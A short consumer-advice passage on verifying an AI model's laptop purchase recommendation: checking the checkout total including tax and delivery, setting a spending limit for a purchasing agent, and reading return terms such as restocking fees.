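The final price is the easiest thing to confirm because it appears at checkout. Checking it takes almost no effort and catches nearly every error in the quoted price. The buyer should compare the total, including tax and delivery, with the assistant's quote and with at least one other seller's total. An agent that makes the purchase itself needs a spending limit that includes those charges.

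Return terms come last because reading them only shows the buyer how expensive a mistake would be and doesn't prevent one. Anyone tempted to skip another check because the laptop can be returned should read the terms before doing so. The Washington State Attorney General warns that some sellers refuse items without their original packaging and that others charge a restocking fee, especially for electronics. A 15% fee on the $900 laptop would add $135 to the $50 cost of returning it.
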